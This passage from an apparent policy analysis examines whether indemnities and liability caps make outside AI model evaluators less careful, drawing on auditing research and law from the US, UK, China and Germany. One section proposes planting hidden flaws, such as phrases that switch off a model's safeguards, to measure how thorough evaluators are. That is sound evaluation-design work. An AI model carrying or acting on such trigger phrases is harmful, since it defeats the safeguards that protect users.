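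An evaluator with few assets has little reason to buy insurance. If the evaluator with $6 million in assets insured against the full $70 million loss, about 91% of its premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people. At a 1% risk, a fair premium would be $700,000, which is more than its fee. Shavell shows that people in this position may rationally buy no cover.

A law could require evaluators to buy insurance. If the insurer could check how they tested, it would charge $700,000 for a thorough evaluation and $2.8 million for a basic one, and any evaluator would spend $100,000 to get the lower price. If the insurer could not check, it would have to charge the same for both, and a fully insured evaluator would have no financial reason to be thorough. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Without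 insurance, the utility might train its operators well to protect its own $200 million, but once covered it might not bother if the insurer cannot see how good the training is.

Compulsory insurance could also push out evaluators that do good work but cannot afford the premium. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the same warning about rules that require a minimum level of assets. Either requirement would be hard on the small nonprofits that now do much of the outside testing, unless developers paid far higher fees.

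### Why make a gatekeeper liable at all?

The standard reason for making evaluators liable, even if they are much poorer than developers, comes from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Liability gives gatekeepers a reason to prevent misconduct that they neither commit nor mainly profit from, which supplements the penalties for the wrongdoers themselves.

Kraakman (1998) explains in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, a survey of the economics, that the success of gatekeeper liability depends on the gatekeeper's assets and expertise and, for deliberate misconduct, largely on how easily a wrongdoer can find a more compliant replacement. Liability would give AI evaluators a reason to find flaws, but it would not give them the power to stop a release, because few have a veto and a developer can usually replace a strict evaluator.

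Liability also raises the price of an evaluation. Hamdani (2003) argues in *Gatekeeper Liability* that this can drive away responsible clients and leave the riskier ones. Suppose the fee rises from $400,000 to $560,000 to cover thorough testing and the remaining liability risk. A responsible developer that values an outside report at $500,000 might now go without one. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous, but needs a clean report to win a large contract, might be willing to pay $2 million.

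However, the higher fee buys a better test. In the model, thorough testing catches three of every four flaws that a basic test would miss, so the second developer is less likely to get its clean report. Hamdani treats this as a tradeoff between the incentive to monitor clients and the damage to the market. The damage would probably be greater in AI than in financial auditing, because listed companies have to buy an audit, while most developers can choose whether to buy an evaluation.

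### Could the developer demand careful testing instead?

Defenders of indemnities can accept everything in the table and still argue that protecting the evaluator doesn't make testing worse. The developer built the model, can fix it, and usually has far more money than the evaluator. A developer that has to pay for every loss has a strong reason to insist on a good test.

Economists make a similar argument about employers. Kraakman explains in a survey that employees who cannot pay damages take too little care, while an employer that must pay for their mistakes will train and supervise them. When both can pay and can bargain easily, it matters little which one the law holds liable, because they can reallocate the cost by contract. Goldberg applied this reasoning to auditors, arguing that if insurance were perfect and insurers could monitor an auditor equally well whoever bought the policy,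 the auditor would behave the same way whether or not investors could sue it. Goldberg conceded that insurance is not perfect, but thought investors who wanted guarantees should buy them by contract.

Mullin and Snyder (2009), in *Should Firms be Allowed to Indemnify Their Employees for Sanctions?*, model a related problem. In their model, an employee can commit a crime that benefits the firm, and the government sometimes convicts innocent people. Employees dislike risk, so if indemnities are banned, even a law-abiding firm has to pay them extra for the chance of a wrongful conviction. The government can usually deter crime at a lower social cost by fining only the firm. Mullin and Snyder conclude that a ban on indemnities is rarely justified.

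Some of this carries over to AI evaluation. A thorough evaluator in the model still has a 1% chance of losing everything. The average loss is $60,000, but a nonprofit that wants to survive might demand much more than that to accept the risk, or might turn down the work. A large developer could bear the same risk easily. An indemnity can therefore make an evaluation cheaper, or make it possible at all, even when no one has been careless.

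The argument works best if the developer is rich, can see how hard the evaluator is working, and wants to know the truth. Suppose it gives a full indemnity and release, so it would bear the whole $70 million. Thorough testing is then worth $2.1 million to the developer, so it would willingly add $100,000 to the fee, specify the tests and inspect the logs. With no clause, the developer in the worked example bore $18.3 million, so thorough testing was worth only about $550,000. If the extra testing cost $1 million, only the developer that had given the indemnity would pay for it.

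That gain comes mostly from assuming that outsiders could not otherwise collect damages from the developer. If courts held each company liable for the full $50 million, the evaluator could contribute at most its $6 million, so the developer would bear $64 million without the clauses and $70 million with them. The clauses would then shift $180,000 of the value of thorough testing from the evaluator, which runs the tests, to the developer, which pays for them and already had a strong incentive.

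The argument also fails if the developer is too poor. Its own $20 million loss would ruin a developer with only $10 million before any outsider sued, so promising to cover outsiders' claims gives it no further reason to be careful. The evaluator may still be careful, but only if it realises that the indemnity is worthless and that outsiders could take its $6 million when the developer fails to pay.

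Even a rich developer may struggle to tell how hard the evaluator is working. It can count the tests and confirm which version of the model the evaluator used, but it will find it much harder to judge how much thought went into finding new ways to attack the model. Kraakman warns in his survey that making a company liable for people it cannot monitor may reduce safety, because those people then face less liability of their own. Evaluators who work in the developer's offices are easier to monitor, but closer supervision makes their findings look less independent.

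The remaining condition, that the developer wants the truth, is the most doubtful. Suppose that finding a flaw would delay a release and cost the developer $10 million. If every missed flaw led to $70 million in losses, the developer would much rather know about it. But if only one missed flaw in ten led to such losses, a miss would cost the developer $7 million on average, and it would be $3 million better off not finding the flaw. Such a developer would not pay for thorough testing, and an indemnity would remove the evaluator's own reason to test thoroughly anyway.

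A written warning can also be used against the developer later. A developer that releases a model after an evaluator warned it of a specific danger will be harder to defend in court than one whose evaluator noticed nothing. Kraakman's survey describes work by the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showing that a company may choose not to look for misconduct if what it learns could make it liable.

Some companies may want an expert's report mainly to show that they consulted an expert. Eckstein and Shapira (2024) criticise public enforcers for treating corporate wrongdoers leniently because the companies relied on outside experts. They propose giving companies this leniency only if the experts faced a meaningful threat of liability, or at least worked transparently. If courts or regulators showed AI developers similar leniency for relying on evaluators, an indemnified evaluator that ran a basic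 test could be more useful to a developer than a strict evaluator.

### Laziness and bias

So far the evaluator has been lazy, saving $100,000 by running a worse test. An evaluator can also test thoroughly, find signs of danger, and play them down to please its client. Indemnities and caps affect these two faults differently.

Suppose the evaluator gets an ambiguous result that a candid report would describe as a serious warning. That report would cost it $1 million in future work from the developer. If it writes a reassuring report instead, there is a 50% chance that outsiders suffer harm and sue it successfully. If losing the suit would cost it $6 million, the reassuring report costs it $3 million on average, so it writes the candid one. If an indemnity reduces that loss to $400,000, the reassuring report costs it only $200,000 on average, which is less than the candid one would cost.

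In this example the evaluator needs more than $2 million at stake to stay candid. If the future work were worth $10 million, the evaluator would need more than $20 million at stake. That is more than it owns, so forbidding the indemnity would not be enough to keep it honest. *Understanding Enron* describes a similar change in auditing during the 1990s, when gatekeepers' expected liability for going along with managers' misbehaviour fell while the rewards for doing so rose. Companies then had to correct their published earnings more often.

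The risk of being sued by the developer does little to deter an evaluator from bias in the developer's favor. A developer that wanted a reassuring report is unlikely to sue because it got one, and if it helped shape the report, a court may bar its claim because it took part in the wrong. Only the risk of claims by outsiders can deter this bias, so an indemnity against those claims is the clause most likely to worsen it. A release of the developer's claims, or a cap on them, mostly removes a reason for the evaluator to work carefully.

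A release can even reduce bias. An evaluator with $6 million might soften an honest warning for fear of losing a lawsuit from the developer, or of paying lawyers to win it. If the developer had given up such claims in advance, the evaluator could write more freely. The parties could get this benefit from a narrow release that covered complaints about unfavourable findings but let the developer sue over missed flaws.

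An indemnity may also bias an evaluator more than ordinary insurance would. Both can make an evaluator careless if the party paying claims cannot observe its work. But an insurer isn't selling the AI product and would rather have the evaluator warn of a problem than pay a claim. A developer may want a favorable evaluation, and an evaluator that depends on the developer's indemnity has a reason to stay on good terms with it, especially if the developer could dispute whether the clause covers a particular claim.

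This dependence may continue after an accident. In an extension of their model, Mullin and Snyder let prosecutors offer an employee a smaller fine in return for evidence against the firm. If the firm has promised to pay the whole fine, the offer can fail because the employee gains nothing by cooperating. This is the main case in which they find a ban on indemnities can be useful. An injured hospital might similarly offer to drop its claim against an evaluator that explained what the developer had known. An evaluator with a full indemnity would have no financial reason to accept.

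Lawmakers could also make protection from liability conditional on reporting concerns. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) examines a proposal to shield gatekeepers from liability if they report suspicions about their clients to a regulator and continue to act in good faith. The article argues that the proposal's success would depend on how this immunity interacts with existing liability. Such immunity would reward evaluators for reporting concerns, whereas an ordinary indemnity protects them whether or not they do.

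### Losses that a developer cannot take over

The model included only damages. If the evaluator would also lose its future business after missing a flaw, and that business were worth more than about $3.3 million, it would test thoroughly even with a full indemnity and release. Likewise, if the evaluator with $1 million in assets expected to earn another $5 million from future work, it would have $6 million at stake and would choose the thorough test.

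Goldberg thought this was usually enough for auditors. An audit firm in effect rents its brand name to clients, who use it to reassure investors. If the firm does careless work, its name becomes less valuable and it has to charge less. Clients might prefer a pliant auditor, but Goldberg argued that banks and large investors would notice because they deal with the same audit firms repeatedly. Goldberg accepted that the problem was more serious for small firms, because outsiders have less reason to investigate their quality.

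Most AI evaluators resemble those small firms. Outsiders may never see a confidential report, so they cannot judge the evaluator by it. A few developers also provide much of the work. An evaluator can therefore damage its reputation with the public while improving it with its customers. Courts and legislatures have relied on market pressure before. They gave technology platforms near-total immunity partly because they speculated that platforms already had enough commercial reason to police bad actors, according to *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025).

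A licence could give evaluators some of the same reason to test carefully that a reputation does, without relying on customers to notice bad testing. If evaluators needed a licence to operate, a regulator could revoke it after a careless evaluation, and no promise by the developer could restore it. The evaluator would risk losing its future earnings, even if it had little money in the bank. But this would do little to deter an evaluator that planned to close soon, or whose staff could easily start again under another name.

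Regulators can also stop others from paying a firm's fine, as the SEC did in its settlement with Prager Metis. But an evaluator still cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell suggests criminal liability for people whose assets are too small for damages to deter them, since they can still be imprisoned, but notes that imprisonment is costly for society.

A developer can pay for an evaluator's criminal defence but cannot take on a prison sentence for them. *Legal Hazard* reports that New Deal-era commentators thought similar payments for company executives could undermine accountability. Criminal law also mostly punishes deliberate wrongdoing, so the threat of prosecution would discourage false reports more than it would discourage careless testing.

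## Do protected auditors do worse work?

Nobody appears to have measured how indemnities or caps affect the work of AI evaluators. The nearest evidence comes from financial auditing, and it is mixed. US auditors gave fewer warnings about failing companies after Congress and some states made auditors harder to sue. UK audits did not measurably change after audit partners gained protection for their personal wealth. Nearly all of this research concerns changes in the law or in the legal form of audit firms rather than clauses in engagement letters.

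### Warnings before bankruptcy

Researchers can rarely watch an auditor at work, so they look for signs of careful work in public documents. A common one is the going-concern warning, which an auditor adds to its report when it seriously doubts that a company will survive the coming year. Companies dislike these warnings, so an auditor with less fear of lawsuits may be more willing to leave one out.

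Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, audit reports, and the Reform Act*, used these warnings to study a 1995 US law that made it harder to bring class actions against auditors and limited many damage awards to the auditor's own share of the blame. They examined the last audit reports of 383 listed companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998. Auditors were less likely to have warned of trouble after the law, even when the researchers accounted for each company's size, financial stress and defaults. Their summary of the study, *The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (2001), adds that auditors gave fewer warnings to mildly stressed companies, where they had more leeway in choosing an opinion.

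The law applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected auditors to compare against. Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners' personal assets*, point out that all the major US audit firms also changed their legal form at about the same time, so nobody can separate the effect of the law from the effect of that change. Because the sample contains only companies that failed, it can show that auditors missed more failures, but not whether they also raised fewer false alarms about companies that survived. If they did, they may have become less willing to issue warnings without becoming less careful.

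State law provides a better comparison, because states differ on whether investors and creditors can sue a negligent auditor. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to give going-concern warnings to distressed companies from states with stricter liability. It also found that after California and New Jersey sharply restricted outsiders' claims, in 1992 and 1995 respectively, auditors became significantly less likely to warn companies in those two states, relative to companies elsewhere.

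This is probably the strongest evidence that liability changes what auditors write. It also concerns claims by outsiders, which are the claims an indemnity covers. But only two states changed their rules, and something else in those states could have changed at the same time.

In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied a different outcome, the money that insurers set aside for future claims. They expected auditors to insist on more cautious reserves in states where outsiders could sue more easily. Using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004, they reported that state liability standards affect auditors' behaviour.

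More cautious auditors are not necessarily more accurate, however. *There's No Place Like Home* found that smaller audit firms were up to 6% more likely to issue a first-time going-concern warning if such warnings had been relatively common in their state the year before. These firms gave more false alarms but missed just as many failures. An AI evaluator could likewise respond to liability by calling every model dangerous, which a researcher who only counted warnings would mistake for careful evaluation.

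### Protecting the careless and protecting their colleagues

Lennox and Li studied a UK reform that gave auditors more protection. In an ordinary partnership, each partner's savings are at risk if any colleague does a careless audit. From 2001, UK audit firms could become limited liability partnerships, which protect the savings of partners who were not at fault. If a firm with $50 million in assets loses a $150 million lawsuit, it loses the $50 million under either form. In an ordinary partnership, all the partners may then have to pay up to $100 million more from their own savings, but in a limited liability partnership only the negligent partner may have to.

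In theory, protecting audit partners from liability for each other's mistakes could improve or worsen audits. Partners have less reason to check each other's work but more reason to be careful in their own, because good work now protects their savings, which a colleague's mistake could previously have wiped out.

The sample covered 392,987 audits by 95 firms between 1999 and 2008. Of those firms, 38 converted to limited liability and 57 kept unlimited liability. Lennox and Li compared the change in each outcome at the firms that converted with the change at the others. In the results below, a t-statistic above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

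| Outcome | Estimated change after conversion | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports with a warning or reservation | −0.030 (statistical model's own units) | −0.45 |
| Unusual accounting estimates that raise profits | −0.001 | −0.29 |
| Unusual accounting estimates in either direction | +0.001 | 0.41 |
| Audit fees | about +1.2% | 0.87 |
| Share of clients that are listed companies | +0.6 percentage points | 4.95 |
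| Share of fees from listed companies | +2.7 percentage points | 6.89 |

Neither fees nor any measure of quality changed significantly. The firms did not lose clients, and investors did not mark down their clients' shares.

Although the result is null, the data are precise enough to make a large fall in warnings unlikely. A small fall is still possible. The first estimate is compatible with a true change of about −0.16 to +0.10, while a client that was losing money scored 0.90 higher on the same scale.

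The main weakness is that firms chose whether to convert. Large firms and those with riskier clients were more likely to convert, and a firm might have converted because it already planned to cut corners. The researchers controlled for differences between firms that stayed constant over the decade, but they could not control for a change in a firm's plans.

For AI contracts, the bigger limitation is that the reform still left the careless partner liable, whereas an indemnity can protect whoever did the careless work.

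Chinese audit firms come closer to that arrangement. Some were companies with limited liability, which protects careless and careful owners alike, and others were partnerships with unlimited liability. Lennox and Li report that Firth, Mo and Wong (2012) found the partnerships more likely to put warnings or reservations in their reports between 2000 and 2004. *Audit firm legal form and fraudulent financial reporting* (2010), which covers listed companies in the same years, reports that fraud was more likely among the clients of the limited liability firms. The partnerships audited between 10% and 15% of listed companies in that period.

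Neither comparison proves that limited liability made auditors do worse work, because a company that plans to falsify its accounts may look for an auditor with little to lose.

From 2010, China required all its audit firms to become limited liability partnerships, which removed the ceiling on what negligent auditors could owe. *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behavior* (He, Pan and Tian, 2017) found that auditors then issued more reports with warnings or reservations, did more to restrain clients from manipulating their profits, and charged higher fees. This is the closest available test of a ban on caps, and it suggests that a ban improves the work but raises its price. But every firm had to convert, so the study could not compare them with firms that permanently kept the old form.

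Lennox and Li offer two explanations for why the UK and Chinese results differ. The UK reform protected only partners who were not at fault, while Chinese companies protected everyone. China also had weaker institutions, so liability may have mattered more because little else kept auditors careful. Both explanations are plausible, and both make the UK result less reassuring about AI evaluators with full indemnities.

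Germany has long capped auditors' liability by law, which made it an obvious case for Gietzmann and Quick (1998) to study in *Capping Auditor Liability*. The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of the cap's effect on audit quality, because a low cap discourages clients from suing over bad audits as well as good ones. Quick (1996), in *The legal liability of auditors in Germany*, thought limited liability was probably one reason Germany had few cases against auditors.

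Two recent changes could produce better evidence. In 2021, Germany raised its liability cap for auditors of listed companies to €16 million, from between €1 million and €4 million, according to Glass Lewis' *Wirecard Accounting Scandal Prompts Germany to Act on Financial Market Integrity*. Researchers could compare how audits of listed and unlisted companies changed afterwards. In the US, the federal appeals court that covers California held in 2025 that section 11 of the Securities Act does not make accountants strictly liable for a client's financial statements, even statements they certified. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision in May 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Review Ninth Circuit Decision Limiting Auditor Liability* (2026). Auditors in the appeals court's region may now face less risk than auditors elsewhere.

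### When clients carry more of the loss

All the legal changes so far altered how much auditors might owe. Mayberry, Park and Zhang (2024), in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, studied a change that moved liability from auditors to their clients and left the total the same. Under the audit interference rule, an auditor sued by its client can use the client's own carelessness as a defense only if it interfered with the audit. Some states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which left clients with more of the loss.

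Clients in those states then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to have to correct their published accounts. *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, Temple University's summary of the research, explains that clients with more at stake demanded better audits, and concludes that clients' incentives can matter more than auditors'.

A cap on client claims has a similar effect, because it moves losses from the evaluator to the developer. The result therefore supports the argument that a developer who bears the loss will insist on careful testing. It is much weaker evidence about indemnities, since the doctrine mainly concerns lawsuits between clients and their auditors. Companies may also correct their accounts less often because errors go unnoticed.

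### Studies of the clauses themselves

In the most relevant study of actual contracts, Louis and colleagues found that protected auditors charged lower fees, and they found no evidence of worse financial reporting. They conclude that regulators' and shareholders' opposition to these agreements is "likely unwarranted". Lower fees could mean that auditors did less work, but since reporting did not measurably deteriorate, it seems more likely that clients got a discount for taking on some of the risk.

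How widely this conclusion applies depends on which clauses the auditors had. When the *Wall Street Journal* reported on auditors' "liability caps" in the mid-2000s, the law professor Sjostrom objected in *Risk Allocation Provisions and Auditor Independence* (2006) that the clauses it cited were not true caps. The law firm Cooley's *WSJ article re increase in reporting of caps on auditor liability* describes terms that send disputes to arbitration, waive punitive damages or stop a client from transferring its claim after a merger. Auditors of listed companies also had good reason to avoid indemnities, because the SEC does not consider an indemnified auditor independent.

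In the earlier model, the evaluator would still have its whole $6 million at stake under a waiver of punitive damages, so the model predicts that it would keep testing carefully. A study that finds no harm from mild clauses is therefore consistent with the theory, but it gives little indication of what a full indemnity and release would do.

*Perceived Changes in Audit Quality and Firm Value* (Louis, Robinson and Sun, 2020) examined how investors reacted when companies disclosed agreements limiting their auditors' liability. Share prices reflect how investors expect audit quality to change, which may differ from how carefully the auditors worked.

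*How Engagement Letter Clauses Affect Overall Risk* surveyed 209 accountants about three protective clauses: one changed how the parties would resolve disputes, one held the auditor harmless, and one limited the client's damages. The accountants planned to gather more evidence and charge higher fees for riskier engagements, even when the letter contained a protective clause. That is mildly reassuring, but the accountants were only reporting what they believed they would do, and few would admit that an indemnity makes them careless.

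The research on clauses therefore consists of two studies of real agreements and a survey. None of them isolates the effect of an indemnity against third-party claims.

### Experiments with real losses

Laboratory experiments can test a cap directly, but only with small sums. In *The case for limited auditor liability*, Koch and Schunk (2007) put participants at risk of losing real money. Koch and Schunk's *Limiting Auditor Liability?* explains that participants under limited liability could cover any loss from their show-up fee. Under unlimited liability, they could lose their own money. The losses were unlikely, and participants did not always know the odds.

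In the experiment, limited liability could produce an efficient level of effort, while unlimited liability produced too much, meaning more was spent on avoiding a loss than the loss would cost on average. A nonprofit that is very afraid of a lawsuit might also be too cautious, repeating tests that almost never find anything or refusing the job. The experiment does not reproduce the pressure a real client can apply, or a claim large enough to close a firm.

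In *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules* (Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter, 2016), participants played firms whose activities might cause a technological disaster. Participants with limited liability spent heavily on prevention when they knew how likely an accident was, but less when they did not. AI evaluators usually don't know how likely a missed flaw is to cause a disaster, so the second result is more worrying for them.

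### What carries over to AI evaluation

These studies give more reason to worry about indemnities against outsiders' claims than about caps on the developer's claims. Auditors gave fewer warnings when California and New Jersey restricted claims by outsiders. When clients bore more of the loss, their accounts got better, or at least no worse. The earlier model predicts the same pattern. But AI evaluation differs from auditing in ways that could strengthen or weaken each effect.

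Financial auditors who fear a lawsuit can follow detailed professional standards and keep records to prove it. AI evaluators have few such standards, so liability may do less to make them careful, and protecting them from it may therefore reduce their care less. But US auditors seem to have cut back their warnings where they had the most leeway, and AI evaluators have leeway almost everywhere. Protection might change how they describe an ambiguous result more than how many tests they run.

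AI accidents could also be rare and very large. Auditors face this problem too. Lennox and Li cite an estimate that an award of €200 million to €400 million could bankrupt one of the four largest UK audit firms, and that €30 million to €40 million could close a smaller one. An evaluator with $6 million would fail after a far smaller accident, so forbidding indemnities would probably improve its work less than the Chinese reform improved audits.

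Protecting AI evaluators from liability is more dangerous than protecting auditors because evaluators have few paying clients. The firms in the UK sample carried out more than 400 audits a year on average, so most could afford to lose a client over an honest report. An evaluator that works for three or four developers may not be able to. Lennox and Li suggest that UK auditors may have stayed careful after gaining protection because they were concerned for their reputations. That motive is weaker for most AI evaluators, so the UK result is a poor guide to how an indemnity would affect their work.

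The lack of lawsuits against AI evaluators makes any prediction less certain. UK auditors sought protection from a threat they knew well, since open claims against the six largest firms had risen from 3 in 1983 to 627 in 1993. If AI evaluators barely think about being sued, an indemnity will not change their work much today, but it might after the first large judgment. If they instead fear an unfamiliar risk, as Koch and Schunk's participants seem to have done, protection could make them more willing to work without making them careless.

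The finding about which jobs auditors accept probably transfers most easily to AI evaluation. After UK audit firms gained protection, they shifted towards listed companies, which are riskier to audit because more people rely on their accounts. The listed share of their clients rose by 0.6 percentage points, a large increase from an average of about 1.6% before. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI evaluators will turn down the most dangerous systems. Protection might persuade some of them to accept, and a test of moderate quality could be better than none.

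### How to measure the effect directly

Researchers could not compare the contracts by waiting for accidents and checking which evaluators had missed the flaw, because that would take too many evaluations. In the earlier model, a basic test left a 4% chance of a missed danger and a thorough test left 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at a statistically significant level, researchers would need about 425 evaluations with each kind of contract. CAISI had completed just over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

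A foundation or government institute could get an answer much sooner by planting the flaws itself. It could hide 20 of them in copies of an open model, such as phrases that switch off the model's safeguards, and hire evaluators to spend a week looking for them. Each evaluator would earn a $50,000 fee, and the sponsor would hold another $40,000 in the evaluator's name.

The sponsor would then assign the contracts at random. Under half of them, the evaluator would lose $2,000 for every planted flaw it missed. Under the rest, a cap would limit its total loss to $4,000, so any miss after the second would cost it nothing. If capped evaluators found 55% of the flaws and the others found 70%, about 24 tests in each group would probably be enough to show the difference, assuming a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within the same test. The sponsor would pay evaluators at most about $4.3 million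 in total.

The same experiment could separate carelessness from bias. The sponsor could tell a random half of each group that the client hopes to release the model soon and has more work to offer. Evaluators would hand over their private logs as well as their reports. A flaw missing from both suggests that the evaluator did not look hard enough, while a flaw in the logs but not the report suggests that the evaluator softened its findings. The sponsor would need more than 48 tests to measure how the promise of future work changes the cap's effect.

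The field may not have 48 independent teams, so some would have to test several models under different terms. That would help, because researchers could see whether the same team's work changes with the terms. The experiment has two main weaknesses: losing $40,000 is not like facing a $50 million lawsuit, and evaluators who know they are being scored may be unusually careful.

Records of real contracts could fill some of that gap. If developers had to disclose their liability terms to a regulator, researchers could count the serious flaws that other people found after each release and compare the counts for evaluators with and without protection. They would still have to adjust for how dangerous each model was, because evaluators may demand the strongest protection for the most dangerous models. Otherwise indemnities could appear to make evaluations worse when the models were just harder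 to evaluate.

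## How do other kinds of auditing and testing divide this risk?

The SEC's ban on indemnities is one of several ways to deal with careless checking. British law lets a company limit its auditor's liability to it if the shareholders agree, while German law sets the limit by statute. Drug companies indemnify the hospitals that run their trials, but not for the hospitals' own mistakes. The societies that certify ships rely on contract terms, favorable court decisions and a treaty to limit their liability.

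### Company audits in the UK

When the City Equitable Fire Insurance Company collapsed in 1922, more than £1.2 million was missing. Its chairman was also the senior partner of its stockbrokers, who held many of its investments. The auditors accepted the stockbrokers' certificate for these investments instead of inspecting them. In *Re City Equitable* (1925), the trial judge found this negligent, but the auditors paid nothing because the company's articles (its internal constitution) excused them from liability for any loss not caused by their own "wilful neglect or default". The liquidator also lost an appeal about the auditors' duties (*Re City Equitable Fire Insurance Company, Ltd*, Lloyd's Law Reports, 1924).

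After the case, the Company Law Amendment Committee (1926), which advised the government, complained that under such articles a director could commit "the grossest negligence" without having to pay for it. It saw "no foundation whatever" for the fear that good people would refuse to serve without protection. It also rejected the argument that shareholders had consented to the articles, because founders have them drafted and shareholders find them very hard to change.

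The argument about consent is weaker for an AI developer, which negotiates its own contract with its evaluator. It still applies to the developer's shareholders, who will probably never see that contract.

The committee wanted to void these clauses for directors, managers and "other officers". It did not mention auditors, but Parliament added them. Section 152 of the Companies Act 1929, reprinted in the handbook *Secretarial practice*, voided any exemption or indemnity for an auditor's negligence in a company's articles or in a contract. Ireland later adopted a similar rule. A speaker in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 1963) explained that if contracts could waive auditors' duties, the law on those duties "would not serve much purpose".

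The *Companies Act 2006* keeps the general ban on companies indemnifying their auditors and extends it to indemnities from other companies in the same group. A company may still repay its auditor's costs of defending a lawsuit or prosecution, but only if the auditor wins or a court excuses the auditor because it acted honestly and reasonably. MusclePharm paid towards its auditor's costs before anyone had decided whether the auditor was at fault. The British rule is fairer to the client, but a small evaluator under it would have to fund its own defence for years and could not be repaid if it settled.

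The Act also created an exception that, since April 2008, has let a company sign a liability limitation agreement with its auditor. The agreement limits what the auditor owes the company for negligence or breach of duty in the audit. Auditors had argued that one very large claim could destroy a major firm, and only four of the largest firms remained after Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

These agreements come with several safeguards:

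- An agreement can cover only one financial year, and must name it.
- The shareholders must approve it, although those of a private company can waive that requirement in advance.
- The shareholders can withdraw their approval before the financial year starts, even if the contract forbids this.
- The company must make whatever disclosure the government's regulations require.
- The limit cannot reduce the auditor's liability below what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances.

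When deciding what is fair, a court must look in particular at the auditor's responsibilities, the purpose of its contract and the standards of its profession. It must ignore whether the company could recover money from someone else. If the limit is too low, the court raises it to a fair amount rather than striking it out. If this rule applied to the $400,000 cap in the worked example and a judge thought $3 million was fair, the evaluator would owe the developer $3 million. Neither party would have known that figure when they signed, which would make the risk difficult to insure.

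CMS Law-Now's *Auditors' liability limitation agreements* (2008) reported that some companies might already have been asked to sign such agreements and that more requests were expected. Large listed companies have nevertheless almost never used them. Shareholders would give up part of a claim in return for, at best, a slightly lower fee, and the company would need their approval again for each year's audit. Directors also have reason to hesitate, because they are the obvious people to sue if the auditor's liability is limited. Companies also listed in the US must consider the SEC's views on auditor independence.

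The low take-up suggests that requiring owners' consent can work almost like a ban when the owners are numerous and sceptical. The same requirement would restrain a private AI developer much less, because a few founders and investors could quickly approve the liability limit.

### Company audits in Germany

In Germany, Section 323 of the Commercial Code caps an auditor's liability for each audit, so the auditor doesn't need to negotiate a limit. The parties cannot agree on a lower cap. The caps depend on the company being audited and on how serious the auditor's fault was.

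| Company audited | Ordinary negligence | Gross negligence | Intentional breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with shares or bonds on a regulated market | €16 million | No cap | No cap |
| Other banks and insurers | €4 million | €32 million | No cap |
| Any other company | €1.5 million | €12 million | No cap |

The usual defence of a statutory cap is that insurers can cover a known maximum. A statutory cap also helps auditors stay independent, because the client does not grant it and so can't use it to reward leniency.

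The cap matters more than it would in many other countries because outsiders can rarely sue. In a case that reached the Federal Court of Justice in November 2018, the lower court accepted that investors use audit opinions to make decisions, but held that the legislature had restricted the auditor's liability under section 323 to claims by the company, which excludes creditors and shareholders (Omnilex, 2018). Outsiders can still sue an auditor that harmed them intentionally and immorally, but this is much harder to prove than carelessness. For ordinary negligence, a cap on the client's claims is therefore close to a cap on everything the auditor could owe.

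The collapse of Wirecard, a payments company, showed how small the old caps were. A Bavarian court decision published by Gesetze Bayern (2021) omits the companies' names, but its dates and sums match Wirecard's. On 28 April 2020, special investigators reported that they could not obtain proper evidence of money in the company's trust accounts. They had received no bank statements for about €1 billion of supposed deposits. The shares fell 26% that day. On 18 June, the regular auditor refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it lacked evidence for €1.9 billion. The company filed for insolvency a week later.

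Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved earlier accounts and blamed an elaborate fraud. Under the law at the time, EY owed Wirecard at most €4 million for each negligent audit, even if the negligence was gross. That was about 0.2% of the missing money. Wirecard's insolvency administrator later sued EY for about €1.5 billion. To recover more than the cap, the administrator would have to show that EY acted intentionally.

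The 2021 reform raised the caps and removed the one for gross negligence in audits of listed companies. According to a statement on the bill from the University of Cologne (2021), the reasons for holding auditors liable are to encourage conscientious audits and to compensate for losses. It argued that both reasons applied equally to BaFin, the financial supervisor, and that the government should consider making BaFin liable for gross failures too. The same argument could apply to the public institutes that test AI models.

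According to Schüppen's *Abschlussprüfung*, the reform that raised the liability caps also banned auditors from giving tax and valuation advice to listed companies, banks and insurers, and ended the options for extending the period before a company must change its auditor. Anyone studying whether the higher caps improved audits would have to separate their effect from that of the other changes.

In the earlier model, the evaluator with $6 million in assets needed to have about $3.3 million at stake before it would test thoroughly. The €1.5 million cap would be too low for that, while the €16 million cap would exceed the evaluator's total assets and so would not protect it. A legislature that copied the German system would have to set caps suited to much smaller firms.

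### Clinical trials

A drug company that sponsors a trial usually designs it and supplies the drug, while a hospital gives the drug to patients and records what happens. The sponsor knows the most about the drug and will profit if it works, so it makes sense for the sponsor to pay if the drug hurts someone, and for the hospital to pay if its staff make a mistake.

The UK has a standard contract that divides the risk of a clinical trial between the sponsor and the hospital. The Department of Health and the drug industry's trade association published the first version in 2003. Under the *Guidance on the use of Model Clinical Trial Agreement (mCTA)* (2026) from IRAS, the UK's online system for research approvals, hospitals in England and Wales must use the contract unaltered unless they get an exceptional waiver. Without one, a sponsor cannot reward a compliant hospital with a better indemnity.

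The indemnity form in IRAS's *Model Clinical Trial Agreement* covers claims by participants injured by the drug, or by a procedure they underwent only because the trial's protocol (its written plan) required it. It also covers legal costs, even if the claim fails. It does not apply "to the extent that" the injury results from the hospital's negligence or failure to follow the protocol. The Irish *Clinical Trial Indemnity Form* (2022) from St Vincent's has the same two exclusions.

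The words "to the extent" let the parties divide a loss. If an AI contract used them and a court attributed 20% of third parties' $50 million loss to the evaluator's negligence, the developer would cover $40 million and the evaluator would bear the remaining $10 million.

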